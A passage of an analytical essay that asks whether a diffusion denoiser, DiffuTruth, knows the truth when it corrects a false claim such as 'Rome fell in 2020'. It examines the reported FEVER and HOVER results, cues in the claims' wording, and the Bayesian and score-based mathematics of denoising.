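# Whether a generative model that restores a false claim to a nearby true one knows the truth

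## The corrected date and the argument built on it

A text denoiser is a computer model that learns to recover a sentence from a damaged copy. Developers mostly want such models for generating text, but researchers at Dell Technologies have used one to detect false statements. *The Energy of Falsehood* (Gautam, Talreja and Jha, 2026) describes their method, DiffuTruth, which adds random noise to a claim, has a denoiser rebuild it, and compares the result with the original. They argue that a true claim comes back with its meaning intact, while a false one drifts towards the nearest true claim. Their example of a false claim is "The Roman Empire fell in 2020", and they give the corrected date as 476, the year the last western emperor lost his throne.

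A model may correct the claim that Rome fell in 2020 by changing the date to 476. Whether this shows that the model knows when Rome fell depends partly on how denoisers work and partly on what counts as knowledge.

Gautam and colleagues use the sentence about Rome to make a different point, that a method measuring only fluency can rate a false claim in ordinary English as highly probable. Their paper twice uses the change from 2020 to 476 to illustrate what their theory predicts, but it contains no output in which their model made that change. The example is therefore hypothetical, though it can still be used to set out the argument, which is about what would follow if a model did this.

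A reconstruction is the text a model returns after removing noise that was added to a sentence. A restoration is a true reconstruction of a false sentence.

### How a model learns to rebuild a sentence

Most text models in use today learn by predicting the next word. In these models, the probability of a whole text is the product of each word's probability given the words before it (Bertolani, Bucciarelli and colleagues, *Diffusion Language Models*, 2026).

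p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

In training, the model assigns each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next in a passage. A procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the token that actually came next gets a slightly higher probability next time. No step checks whether the passage is true. If a typing error has changed 476 to 1476, the adjustment raises the probability of 1476.

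A denoiser instead learns by repairing damaged text. A program damages a sentence from the training text, and the model tries to restore it. The program then scores the attempt against the original and adjusts the model's parameters. A diffusion model, the type of denoiser in DiffuTruth, trains on many levels of damage, from slight to total. To write something new, it starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps, revising the whole text at each step and using the words on both sides of a gap as evidence. To rebuild a particular sentence, one damages it partway and runs the cleaning steps from there. Gautam and colleagues chose a moderate amount of noise, enough that the model cannot simply copy the claim but little enough that the general sense survives.

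The denoiser is trained to return the sentence that was there before the noise was added, and in the Rome case that sentence contained 2020. By that standard, the model makes a mistake when it answers 476. This doesn't refute the argument, since a copyist who silently corrects a wrong date also fails at copying but may still know the right date. It does mean that training never rewarded the model for correcting false sentences as such.

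The survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) divides denoisers into models that clean up noisy vectors and then decode them into text, and models that fill in missing words.

The vectors are embeddings, lists of numbers that stand for words inside the model. In DiffuTruth each list is 768 numbers long. The noise is a random quantity mixed into every number:

noised embedding = √ᾱ × original embedding + √(1 − ᾱ) × random noise

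Here ᾱ falls from nearly 1, where there is hardly any noise, to nearly 0, where there is almost only noise. *DiffuSeq* (2022), which Gautam and colleagues build on, works this way. *FlowLM* (2026) describes DiffuSeq's training loss as the squared distance between the clean embeddings and the model's estimate of them, plus a term that keeps the embeddings convertible back into words. The noise blurs "2020" gradually instead of removing it in one step, and the blurred version may be about as close to other years as to 2020. Bertolani and colleagues list as one difficulty of the approach that a small change in the numbers can change the meaning disproportionately.

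Word-filling models add noise to the words directly, replacing a word with either a blank (masking) or a random other word (swapping). *BERT* (2018) introduced a widely used model trained this way. In its example, "my dog is hairy" reaches the model as "my dog is" followed by a blank. BERT's training selects 15% of the words. Most of these become blanks, but a tenth become random words, with nothing to mark which ones. Diffusion models are trained with any share of the words replaced, up to all of them. Masking is now the dominant method among them, according to Bertolani and colleagues, though *GRAFT* (2026) reports that recent embedding models have also caught up with next-word models in quality. Gautam and colleagues call their denoiser "discrete", a term usually used for masking and swapping. But they add noise to embeddings, so it belongs with the embedding denoisers, even though it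 starts from BERT's parameters.

If masking removes "2020" from "The Roman Empire fell in 2020", the model fills the gap without receiving the false date, so it cannot respond to the error. If masking removes "Roman Empire" instead, the model could sensibly produce "The stock market fell in 2020", which is true and so counts as a restoration, but corrects nothing about Rome. With swapped words or noised embeddings, something still occupies the date's position, and the model has to weigh it against the rest of the sentence.

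### The argument in four premises

To get from a correction of this sort to the conclusion that the model knows when Rome fell, one needs four premises:

1. The model turned a false claim into a true one.
2. It did so because of something it had learned about the matter, and not by chance or from a surface cue.
3. What it had learned is that the claim is true, and not only that its wording is common.
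4. A state of that sort, used in that way, is knowledge.

Gautam and colleagues do not state the argument in this form and may not accept its conclusion, but they assert something close to its middle step. In their account, the factual statements a model learns from form a surface in the space of all possible texts. True claims are "attractors" on that surface, points to which a disturbed sentence returns, and denoising moves a false claim to the nearest valid region. Truth is then "a topological property of the generative manifold" and more than a label people attach. But they advise users to treat the DiffuTruth score as a "consistency metric", not a "truth score", and they leave the automatic repair of false statements to future work.

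A reader can check whether the model turned a false claim into a true one by reading both sentences and looking up the date. The date is open to some dispute, because 476 is a convention. The eastern half of the empire lasted until 1453, so 1453 would also be a defensible answer.

One correct result is not enough to show that the model restores the date because of what it learned. A model that replaced dates at random would sometimes produce 476, and only repetition over many claims and many draws of noise can rule out luck. It is harder to rule out that the model relies on cues. Suppose it had learned only that sentences about Roman emperors tend to contain early dates. That would be enough to reject 2020, but not to prefer 476 to 410, when the Visigoths sacked Rome. A model that reliably produces 476 must be using more specific information.

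The argument is most open to challenge in its claim that this something concerns truth and not merely usage. The Rome example is a poor test of that claim because the true date is also the one people most often write in such a sentence.

The premise about knowledge is philosophical, and the verdict on a given model can change with the definition. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) used several standard definitions to test whether Llama-3-8B, a small open model, knows that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that platypuses are mammals, that they lay eggs, and that mammals do not lay eggs. It therefore failed the definition of knowledge as true belief that coheres with everything else one believes. It met the definition of knowledge as true belief with a justification, because it could produce a correct step-by-step explanation. Fierro and colleagues also asked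 105 people, most of them philosophers or computer scientists, whether large language models currently know anything. Among the philosophers, 54% said no and 11% said yes; among the computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes.

### The rival explanation

The model may have returned 476 for reasons unrelated to truth. Every trained model has a prior, the probability it gives a text before it takes the corrupted input into account. The frequency prior is this prior to the extent that it reflects how often a claim, or wording like it, occurred in training. On the rival explanation, sentences that date the fall of Rome to 476 are common, those that date it to 2020 are very rare, and the noise removed enough of the original date for this difference to determine which date the model returned.

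*Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022) points out that engineers have for decades used the likelihood of words to recover text from unreliable sources such as scanned pages and recorded speech. A scanning program that reads a smudged year as 476 because that year fits the surrounding words does something very like what the denoiser does, and few people would say the program knows Roman history.

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, gives the philosophical version. When a user types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and a model continues with "Neil Armstrong", the user has really asked which words are likely to follow those words in human writing. The same is true when the model completes "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" with "the Shire", or "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star". The model performs the same operation in all three cases, though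 a reader sees a fact about the world, a fact about a novel and a scrap of verse. Similarly, a denoiser given a sentence in which Frodo returns to Mordor might well restore "the Shire", even though no real event makes that answer right. Shanahan argues that knowing a word is likely to come next is different from knowing the fact that the finished sentence states.

The strongest form of this explanation allows the model as much structure as one likes. The model may have generalised over thousands of phrasings, may connect the date with the names of the last emperor and the general who deposed him, and may produce a sentence that nobody ever wrote. The explanation therefore does not depend on the model pasting in a memorised sentence, a picture of language models that Shanahan himself rejects. On the rival view, all this structure is still a model of how people write. Writers mostly give the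 right date for the fall of Rome because it is right, so a good model of their writing will mostly return the right date. The truth of the claim explains the writing and the writing explains the output, so we do not need to suppose that the model has registered the truth.

A defender of the argument can reply that most people learned the date in much the same way. Hardly anyone who knows that Rome fell in 476 has examined the evidence; they read the date or a teacher told them. Shanahan answers that people can afterwards look things up, ask someone better informed, argue, and change their minds in response to evidence, checking their beliefs against standards outside themselves. A bare language model cannot do this because it has no access to anything beyond its text. He allows that the case is less clear for a larger system that includes a model and can consult outside sources.

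Both explanations predict 476. They make different predictions when the usual wording is false, and when a true claim and a similar false one are equally common in the training text.

### Stored, recognised, known

The question is difficult partly because "the model knows when Rome fell" can mean at least three things: that the model has stored the date, that it recognises 2020 as an error, or that it knows the date in a fuller sense.

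Storage is the least demanding. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) define it by behaviour in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. A model "encodes" a fact if it can reproduce it in at least one setting that resembles the training text, such as a Wikipedia passage that stops just before the relevant name or date. More than half of its gradable answers must be correct. Shanahan does not object to this way of speaking. He says that a model may store or contain knowledge as an encyclopedia does, and that nobody thinks an encyclopedia literally knows what is printed in it.

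Recognising the error means registering 2020 as wrong. Training with swapped words comes nearest to teaching this. *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?* (2022) notes that a model trained with random swaps has to decide whether each word is original or corrupted. But the model learns to detect words that don't belong in their place, which only partly overlaps with detecting falsehood. If a random swap happened to make a false training sentence true, the training would still label the true word as corrupted. Recognition and storage can also occur without each other. A model might treat 2020 as out of place in any sentence about the fall of an ancient empire and have no date to offer instead. Or it might complete "The Roman Empire fell in" with 476 every time, yet leave 2020 alone when the sentence already contains it.

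Calderon and colleagues say a model knows a fact only if it answers correctly across different phrasings and in both directions. For example, a model that can say that Oasis played its first concert at the Boardwalk club may be unable to say which famous band played its first concert there, though it may still pick the right answer from a list. Even strong models store many facts that they don't know in this sense. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% of the 2,150 facts in the test, but failed to recall 25–33% of them unless they could work through intermediate steps before answering.

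Some researchers use a different standard. Fierro and colleagues trace much of the research on knowledge in language models to a 2019 study by Petroni and others, which counted a model as knowing a fact if it correctly filled in one blank, as in "The capital of Germany is ___". Restoring a masked date is almost the same test, so by that standard the argument from the Rome example is short and easy. Calderon and colleagues would take the same result as evidence that the model stores the fact, and would then ask it which empire fell in 476.

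## The experiment behind the claim, and what it left unmeasured

Gautam and colleagues tested DiffuTruth on 2,000 short claims, half of them true and half false. The test is relevant to the first two premises of the argument, that the model turns false claims into true ones and that it does so because of something it has learned about the subject. But they measured how well a score separates true claims from false ones, and a method could do that fairly well without ever turning a false claim into a true one.

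### How the test worked

The claims came from two datasets for research on automatic fact-checking. FEVER contains about 185,000 claims, which annotators wrote by taking facts from Wikipedia and changing the meaning of many of them. Annotators then labelled each claim as supported by Wikipedia, refuted by it, or impossible to settle from it. HOVER's 26,171 claims are longer, and checking one requires combining information from two to four Wikipedia articles.

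Gautam and colleagues took BERT-base, a version of BERT with 110 million parameters, and trained it as a denoiser for 3,000 steps. Their training set consisted of 20,000 FEVER claims, all from the supported class. They then tested the model on 500 supported and 500 refuted claims from FEVER, and on the same numbers from HOVER, which had played no part in the training. Each test claim went through the same steps:

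1. A program turned the claim into embeddings and added noise up to step 500 of a 1,000-step schedule, which Gautam and colleagues call a 50% noise level.
2. The denoiser rebuilt a sentence from the noisy version in 50 cleaning steps.
3. A second model, trained to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, compared the claim with the reconstruction.

The second model's probability of a contradiction is the DiffuTruth score, which they call semantic energy:

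semantic energy = P(contradiction | original claim, reconstruction)

If the first model changed the date in "The Roman Empire fell in 2020" to 476, the second model should put the probability of a contradiction near 1, and DiffuTruth would flag the claim as false. A claim that the first model returned unchanged should score near 0. Neither model receives any evidence about the claim.

How much of a claim survives a noise level of 50% depends on the noise schedule, and Gautam and colleagues give two in their appendix. In one, the noise added per step grows linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. On that schedule ᾱ is about 0.08 at step 500, so the original embedding enters the mixture with a weight of 0.28 and the noise with a weight of 0.96. The other is a square-root schedule, which would leave more of the original. Which one they used matters because if little of a date survives, the denoiser has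 to supply one from what it learned in training, whether the original date was true or false.

### The results on FEVER and HOVER

Gautam and colleagues report their results as AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random false claim as more suspect than a random true one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. They compared semantic energy with two simpler scores. Raw reconstruction error is the distance between the embeddings of the claim and its reconstruction, regardless of what the two sentences mean. For the wording-only baseline, a model of the same type as the contradiction judge compares the claim with the sentence "This is a true statement", without using a denoiser. They also built a hybrid that weights the wording-only baseline and semantic energy equally.

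| Score | AUROC on FEVER | AUROC on HOVER |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic energy | 0.640 | 0.566 |
| Wording-only baseline | 0.710 | 0.525 |
| Hybrid of these two | 0.725 | 0.566 |
| Raw reconstruction error | 0.541 | 0.589 |

On FEVER, semantic energy did worse than the baseline that uses only a claim's wording. The 0.725 in the abstract is the hybrid's score. Gautam and colleagues credit semantic energy alone with "0.70+" in their introduction, but they report 0.640 in their results, and none of their tables gives a higher figure for it.

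At 50% noise, the hybrid beat the wording-only baseline by 0.015, with standard deviations of 0.007 and 0.008 over three runs. At the other four noise levels they tried (10%, 25%, 75% and 90%), it scored between 0.612 and 0.682, so adding the denoiser made the baseline worse. They seem to have chosen the noise level on the same claims they used to report the gain, since the two figures for 50% noise are identical, and this tends to inflate a result. They call the hybrid state of the art among unsupervised methods, but they compared it only with the scores above and with chance.

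Gautam and colleagues put more emphasis on HOVER, where they say their method beats the baselines by over 4%. It beats the wording-only baseline by that much, but raw reconstruction error did best. If false claims had drifted towards true ones, a score designed to detect contradictions should have detected this better than a plain distance, but it did so only on FEVER.

They also point out that semantic energy fell by only 11.6% between FEVER and HOVER, while the wording-only baseline fell by 26.1%. These percentages are calculated from the full scores, which include the 0.5 expected from guessing. Measured from 0.5, semantic energy lost a little over half of its advantage (from 0.140 to 0.066) and the baseline lost almost nine-tenths (from 0.210 to 0.025). Semantic energy therefore holds up better on unfamiliar claims, but its remaining advantage over guessing is small.

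### No count of restorations

Checking the first premise would require reading the reconstructions of the 500 refuted FEVER claims and counting the true ones, which Gautam and colleagues don't report doing. Semantic energy can't replace that count, because the score depends on whether the meaning changed, not whether the new meaning is true. A model that changed 2020 to another wrong year, 1815, would get the same score as one that changed it to the correct year, 476. A model that replaced the whole claim with an unrelated truth, such as "The Roman Empire had a large army", would get a low score, since the two sentences don't contradict each other.

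The AUROC doesn't measure whether the reconstructions are true, as a simplified case shows. Suppose that every reconstruction either flatly contradicts the claim or keeps its meaning. An AUROC of 0.640 then means that the model contradicted 28 percentage points more of the false claims than of the true ones, for example 60% against 32%. On HOVER the gap would be 13 points. The AUROC would be the same even if the model had replaced every contradicted false claim with another falsehood. And because any sentence that contradicts a true one is false, the model in this example would have turned 32% of the true claims into falsehoods.

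Gautam and colleagues have good reason to call the score a "consistency metric". They also warn in their ethical remarks that a model trained on Wikipedia might enforce majority viewpoints as absolute truth.

### Cues in the wording of the claims

The second premise is hard to establish with FEVER because the wording of a claim often gives away its label.

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained a BERT classifier on FEVER claims without any evidence. It chose the correct label out of three for 61.7% of the claims in the development set, compared with 33.3% for always choosing the same label. They traced much of this to the annotators, who often made a claim false by adding a negation. In the training set, refuted claims contain 83% of the occurrences of "did not", 88% of "failed to" and 90% of "yet to". In the development set, they contain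 at least 90% of the occurrences of each phrase.

A classifier might also do well without evidence by using knowledge of the world. To test this, Schuster and colleagues trained a different claim-only classifier twice, once with pretrained word embeddings and once with random ones. It scored 57.3% with the pretrained embeddings and 54.1% with the random ones. They concluded that world knowledge was probably not the main reason for the classifier's success.

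Claim-only accuracy is higher still when only the supported and refuted claims remain. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, Thorne and Vlachos (2020) found that RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, reached 79.09% on these claims without evidence and 92.24% with it.

The 79.09% should probably be compared with 50%, because the development set has about equal numbers of each label, as the 33.3% baseline implies. The labels are less balanced in FEVER as a whole. *FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021) lists 93,367 supported and 43,107 refuted claims there, so a classifier that always answered "supported" would be right about 68% of the time on those claims.

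The DiffuTruth hybrid classified 66.1% of its balanced FEVER claims correctly. This isn't a fair comparison of methods, because RoBERTa was trained on labelled false claims and DiffuTruth wasn't. But it does show that the wording of FEVER's claims contains more than enough information to account for DiffuTruth's performance on that dataset.

A denoiser trained only on supported claims could still react to these cues, because it learns what supported claims look like, and they seldom contain phrases such as "did not". Schuster and colleagues quote a refuted FEVER claim, "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers". After noise has blurred this sentence, the denoiser may well produce "Magic Johnson played for the Lakers". The second model then finds a contradiction, and DiffuTruth correctly flags the original. The reconstruction is true, so it counts as a restoration, but the denoiser needed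 no information about Magic Johnson to produce it. The same tendency would turn the true claim "Magic Johnson did not play for the Celtics" into a false one.

This objection doesn't apply to the Rome example, because "The Roman Empire fell in 2020" contains no negation and has the form of an ordinary supported claim. But nobody has reported what share of DiffuTruth's successes were of that type. Gautam and colleagues didn't give separate results for claims with and without negations, which would have let them check.

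HOVER provides a partial check, because the wording-only baseline detected almost no cues there and semantic energy still reached 0.566. The cues that this baseline detects are therefore unlikely to explain all of the signal. FEVEROUS, a later dataset, would be a better check because Aly and colleagues monitored the association between words and labels while annotators were still writing its claims. A claim-only BERT classifier reached 58% on it, compared with 56% for always choosing the most common label. However, FEVEROUS claims average about 25 tokens, compared with 9 in FEVER, so a poor result might only mean that a small denoiser can't rebuild sentences that long.

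### Correcting claims with and without evidence

Researchers in the neighbouring field of factual error correction have made the counts that the DiffuTruth experiment lacks, though with other models. In this field, a system has to rewrite a claim so that it is true, usually with the help of Wikipedia passages. Thorne and Vlachos (2021), in *Evidence-based Factual Error Correction*, built a test for the task from FEVER, using the original facts that annotators had altered to make the claims.

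Most of their systems had two parts, one that blanked out the words that seemed wrong and one that filled the blanks. The second part was usually T5, a model that reads one text and writes another, and it received the evidence as well as the blanked claim. For comparison, they also had BERT fill the blanks without evidence, which is fairly close to the Rome case. Human raters then judged 200 outputs from each system. An output counted as corrected only if it was intelligible, agreed with the evidence, and improved on the original claim.

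| System | What it read while rewriting | Outputs corrected |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, with blanks for words missing from the retrieved passages | The claim only | 15.0% |
| BERT, with blanks chosen through a fact-checking model | The claim only | 3.4% |
| T5, trained to fill blanks (best version) | The claim and retrieved passages | 40.0% |
| T5, trained on altered claims paired with the original facts | The claim and passages chosen by annotators | 68.9% |

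Even the 15.0% overstates what BERT did on its own, because the retrieved passages had determined which words were likely wrong and should be blanked out, and BERT only had to replace them. The sample also seems to have included claims that were already true, so none of these figures is exactly the rate at which a system corrects false claims.

In other ways the figures may be too low. BERT was not trained for this task. It filled each blank with the most likely word, and more than half of its outputs were unintelligible. The blanks often replaced nearly every word that carried meaning, whereas a diffusion model still has a noisy version of each word to work from and revises its sentence many times. A larger model would also have more facts to draw on. BERT's results are still relevant to DiffuTruth because Gautam and colleagues built their denoiser from a model of the same size and family.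 In the error-correction version of FEVER, the training and test claims are about different people, places and works. If the same is true of the claims Gautam and colleagues used, training on 20,000 supported claims could have taught their denoiser the style of a true claim but few of the facts it needed for the test, and the rest would have had to come from BERT.

Thorne and Vlachos also tried to find the errors without evidence. They hypothesized that a model with knowledge of the world would give a low probability to words that contradict the facts, which is close to the idea behind DiffuTruth. They therefore blanked out the words to which BERT gave the lowest probability, and a T5 model filled the blanks with the help of evidence. The output scored 0.389 on SARI, an automatic measure of agreement with the reference correction that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.390 when the blanks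 were placed at random. BERT's low-probability words were apparently no better a guide to the error than a random choice. When BERT filled the blanks as well, so that no evidence was used, the score was 0.289.

Counting true outputs would also have problems, as some examples in this work show. One system replaced a claim about the length of Maria Theresa's reign with one about her date of birth. For the claim "Ghost, the film was released in 1994", the program blanked out the words before the year but left 1994 in place, so the system could not insert the correct year, 1990, even though it was in the evidence. A restoration helps the argument only if the model changed the false part of the claim.

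In *Zero-shot Faithful Factual Error Correction*, Huang, Chan and Ji (2023) had raters judge separately whether each output was true and whether it followed from the evidence. For a blank-filling T5 system, 47.1% of the outputs on FEVER were true and 41.2% followed from the evidence. About 6% of the outputs were therefore true without support from the passage, so they came from what the model had stored or from luck.

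Huang and colleagues treat such outputs as faults, since a user who supplies evidence wants the system to rely on it. These outputs are the interesting cases for whether a model knows the truth, but the paper's example is not encouraging. Given evidence that the series Fuller House airs on Netflix, the system wrote that it isn't airing on HBO. A model can easily produce truths of this sort, because most series don't air on most channels.

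### The missing control

Gautam and colleagues trained their denoiser only on supported claims, and they present this as an advantage because the method needs no false examples. But training this way leaves open why false claims drifted more than true ones. The model may favour true claims, or it may alter any sentence unlike those in its training set, which happened to be true. Their theory doesn't separate these possibilities, because it assumes that a model trained only on true claims learns what is true.

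A control experiment could separate the two explanations by training the same denoiser on 20,000 refuted claims, leaving everything else unchanged, and repeating the test. If semantic energy measures resemblance to the training set, the model should tend to return false claims intact and change true ones, and the AUROC should fall below 0.5. If the model learned facts during BERT's earlier training and retains them through 3,000 steps of training on falsehoods, the AUROC should stay above 0.5. FEVER has more than enough refuted claims for this experiment, but Gautam and colleagues did not run it.

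He, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factual Error Correction by Learning to Inject Factual Errors*, nearly ran this control for a different purpose. They wanted many false claims paired with true ones to train a corrector, so they trained a T5 model, which they call a corruptor, to rebuild refuted FEVER claims from copies with some words blanked out. They then gave it true claims with 30% of the words blanked out. From "The Second Punic War ended in 201 BC" it produced one version in which the war ended in 218 BC and another in which it ended in 201 AD, even though the passages it could read included the right date.

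The corruptor didn't always introduce an error, and He and colleagues discarded sentences that strayed too far from the original or that the evidence neither supported nor refuted. These two filters made only a modest difference. A corrector trained on the filtered sentences scored 65.59 out of 100 on SARI, and one trained without the two filters scored 64.12.

This is the Rome example in reverse, but the comparison with DiffuTruth is loose. The corruptor filled in blanks rather than restoring blurred embeddings, and it could read evidence. In training, the blanks replaced words that were absent from that evidence, so the corruptor learned to write something the evidence didn't support. A denoiser trained on refuted claims without evidence might behave differently, especially if those claims contradicted one another. Still, the corruptor learned by rebuilding damaged sentences, much as DiffuTruth's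 denoiser did, and because its training sentences were false, it learned to make true claims false.

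## Why a denoiser returns the most probable nearby claim

The corruptor that He and colleagues trained on false sentences made true claims false. A standard rule of probability explains why training text has this effect and why a denoiser might change 2020 to 476. The rule combines two quantities, neither of which measures whether a claim is true.

### What a well-trained denoiser computes

Call the original sentence x and its corrupted version z. One can write the probability that both occur in two ways. It is the probability of x times the probability that the noise turns x into z, and it is also the probability of z times the probability that z came from x:

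p(x) × p(z | x) = p(z) × p(x | z)

Dividing both sides by p(z) gives Bayes' rule:

p(x | z) = p(z | x) × p(x) / p(z)

The left side is the posterior, the probability of each possible original x given the corrupted input z. Since p(z) is the same for every candidate, the posterior is proportional to p(z | x) × p(x).

The factor p(z | x), called the likelihood, is the probability that the noise would turn a particular candidate into this input. It depends only on the noise process. For noised embeddings like those in DiffuTruth,

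p(z | x) ∝ exp(−‖z − √ᾱ x‖² / 2(1 − ᾱ))

so the likelihood falls as the distance between the input and the candidate's scaled embedding grows. A nearby claim is one for which this distance is small. With more noise the likelihood falls more gently, and claims that were easy to tell apart become almost equally good explanations of the input.

The other factor, p(x), is the prior. The likelihood favours the sentence that went in, while the prior favours text like the training text.

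Noise corrupts true and false sentences in the same way, so truth doesn't affect the likelihood. It can affect the prior only indirectly, if people write the true claim more often than nearby false ones.

A denoiser learns to approximate the posterior because training rewards it for giving a high probability to the original sentence. Over many rounds, a model scores best when its probabilities match how often each original was the source of a given corrupted input. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a current text diffusion model in which a neural network approximates the true posterior over the original words, which is required to reverse the noise.

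### A worked example with four dates

Suppose the sentence "The Roman Empire fell in …" can end in only four ways. The model's prior is 0.80 for 476, 0.15 for 1453, 0.0499 for 410 and 0.0001 for 2020. These numbers and the likelihoods below are invented.

The input is a noised version of the sentence with 2020. Under heavy noise, let each of the other dates be 0.02 times as likely as 2020 to have produced this input. Under light noise, let that figure be 0.00001. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood and dividing by the total gives the posterior:

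| Date | Prior | Posterior under heavy noise | Posterior under light noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 476 | 0.8000 | 0.796 | 0.073 |
| 1453 | 0.1500 | 0.149 | 0.014 |
| 410 | 0.0499 | 0.050 | 0.005 |
| 2020 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.909 |

The prior can be thought of as a count, although a real prior depends on more than counts. Out of 10,000 training sentences, 8,000 give 476 and one gives 2020. Under heavy noise, the 476 sentences together are 160 times (8,000 × 0.02) as likely as the 2020 sentence to have produced this input. Under light noise they are only 0.08 times as likely, so the input very likely came from the 2020 sentence.

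Whether the model corrects the date therefore depends on the noise level. With the same prior, it corrects the date under heavy noise and copies it under light noise. Here 476 is 8,000 times as probable as 2020 under the prior, so the model returns 476 whenever the noisy input is less than 8,000 times as likely under 2020 as under 476.

If the priors of 476 and 1453 are swapped, the model under heavy noise "corrects" 2020 to 1453, the other defensible date, with the same probability of about 0.80. A false claim can have several true neighbours, not only the "nearest factual neighbor" that Gautam and colleagues describe, and the prior and the noise determine which one the model returns.

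If 410 had the 0.80 instead, the model would return a wrong date. The calculation would also be the same if 2020 were the true date and 476 a common mistake. The model can overwrite a rare truth surrounded by more common falsehoods as easily as a rare falsehood surrounded by truths, and DiffuTruth would then flag the rare truth.

A denoiser also doesn't always return the most probable claim. Under heavy noise, a program that picks the top candidate returns 476 every time, while one that samples from the posterior returns 1453 in about 15% of runs and 410 in about 5%. A single result of 476 could come from either program.

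### The slope of probability

Gautam and colleagues put their theory in the language of slopes and forces, and this language has an exact basis. Embedding denoisers usually learn by minimising squared error, and the guess that does this best is the average of all possible originals, weighted by the posterior. If the noise is simply added to the original and has variance σ², this average obeys a short formula:

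best estimate of x = z + σ² × slope of log p(z)

The slope, which researchers call the score, points in the direction where log-probability rises fastest. Statisticians call the result Tweedie's formula, after Maurice Tweedie, who shared it in a personal communication. Miyasawa published it independently in 1961, according to *A noise-corrected Langevin algorithm and sampling by half-denoising* (2024).

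*Generalized Compressed Sensing for Image Reconstruction with Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2024) sets out the proof in a few lines. The probability of the noisy input, p(z), is a sum of bell curves, one centred on each possible original x and weighted by its prior. The slope of each curve at z is its height there times (x − z)/σ². Adding these slopes and dividing by p(z) turns the heights into posterior probabilities, so the result is the posterior average of x minus z, all divided by σ². Rearranging this gives the formula.

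For noise that also shrinks the original, as in DiffuTruth, *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the corresponding version. In the notation used here it is:

√ᾱ × best estimate of x = z + (1 − ᾱ) × slope of log p(z)

So a denoiser moves its input uphill in probability. As *Solving Linear Inverse Problems Using the Prior Implicit in a Denoiser* (2020) stresses, this is the probability of noisy inputs, not of clean text. One can picture p(z) as the prior after blurring. With little blur, every sentence that has any probability has its own narrow peak, including the one with 2020. With more blur, the peaks merge, and the sentence with 2020 ends up on the slope of the large peak at 476.

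However, the average may not correspond to any sentence. If the model represented years as plain numbers, the posterior average under heavy noise would be about 626, a date that none of the four candidates contains. Real embeddings have the same problem. Removing the noise in many small steps can let the model settle on one candidate, but doesn't always. Google DeepMind reports that embedding models often drift into empty regions between words, where rounding to the nearest word gives unrelated and incoherent text. Some of DiffuTruth's contradictions could come from this kind of failure rather than from movement towards a fact.

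### Energy, manifold and attractor

In this setting, the energy of a text is the negative logarithm of its probability, up to an additive constant. In the invented prior, the sentence with 476 has an energy of 0.22 and the one with 2020 has an energy of 9.21. Calling a claim "low-energy" therefore means only that it is probable under the model, not that it is true. DiffuTruth's semantic energy is a different quantity, based on a second model's judgement of contradiction.

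Gautam and colleagues connect the two by treating the drift between a claim and its reconstruction as a stand-in for energy. An older result gives a reason to doubt this. A denoising autoencoder is a model that learns to reproduce its input from a corrupted copy. In *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, Alain and Bengio (2012) showed that the change such a model makes to its input captures the slope of log-probability, and noted that this contradicts earlier readings of reconstruction error as an energy. *Representation Learning* (2012) discusses their work and earlier theoretical work by Vincent (2011) on what autoencoders learn.

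The difference between slope and height matters because the slope is zero at the top of a small hill as well as a large one, so a model may return an improbable claim almost unchanged. Under light noise, the sentence with 2020 hardly moves, yet its energy is still 9.21. Gautam and colleagues observed something similar. They say raw reconstruction error did so poorly on FEVER because models can rebuild lies accurately if the sentences are grammatically simple.

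*Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) notes that the older result held only for continuous inputs, squared error and vanishingly small Gaussian noise. Tweedie's formula holds at any noise level, but it describes the blurred probability. DiffuTruth uses a lot of noise and many cleaning steps, and neither result implies that the total drift measures a claim's energy.

A manifold here is a thin region of the embedding space that contains nearly all the probable texts. In the simplest case, the data follow a bell curve in every direction. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) shows that the best denoiser then multiplies the input's distance from the centre in each direction by λ/(λ + t²), where λ is the variance of the data in that direction and t² is the variance of the noise. With t² = 1, the denoiser keeps 80% of the input's deviation in a direction where the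 data vary a lot (λ = 4), but only about 1% where they hardly vary (λ = 0.01). It therefore roughly projects its input onto the directions in which training examples differ from one another.

This flattening may or may not correct a wrong year for the fall of Rome. If training sentences about the fall of empires contain many different years, changing the year is one of the directions the denoiser does not flatten. The mathematics supports a manifold of probable text, not the manifold of truth that Gautam and colleagues assume. The two are the same only if probable sentences are true and improbable ones are false.

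Each attractor has a basin, the set of starting texts that repeated denoising brings back to it. In *Language Diffusion Models are Associative Memories Capable of Retrieving Unseen Data* (2026), Pham, Zaki and colleagues examined how training creates basins in text models, starting with a simplified model in which each "word" is either +1 or −1. Training strengthens the links between values that occur together, and it concentrates on the examples whose correct values have the narrowest lead over the alternative. The wider the lead, the more of the surrounding values can be wrong before the model stops recovering the original. The examples don't have to be true for this to work, so a consistently repeated error would get a basin in the same way.

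It also doesn't require an energy function. The predictions for different positions need not be consistent with a single function that assigns an energy to every point, so "energy" may be only a metaphor for models of this kind, even though attractors exist.

### Memorised and generalised text

Bayes' rule describes an ideal denoiser. A real one is trained on a limited number of sentences, and its output for a false claim depends partly on how many.

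Pham and colleagues trained diffusion models of several sizes on growing fractions of LM1B, a large collection of English sentences, using noise that replaced words with random others. They then corrupted sentences from the training set and sentences the models had never seen, and measured how many of the corrupted words the models recovered.

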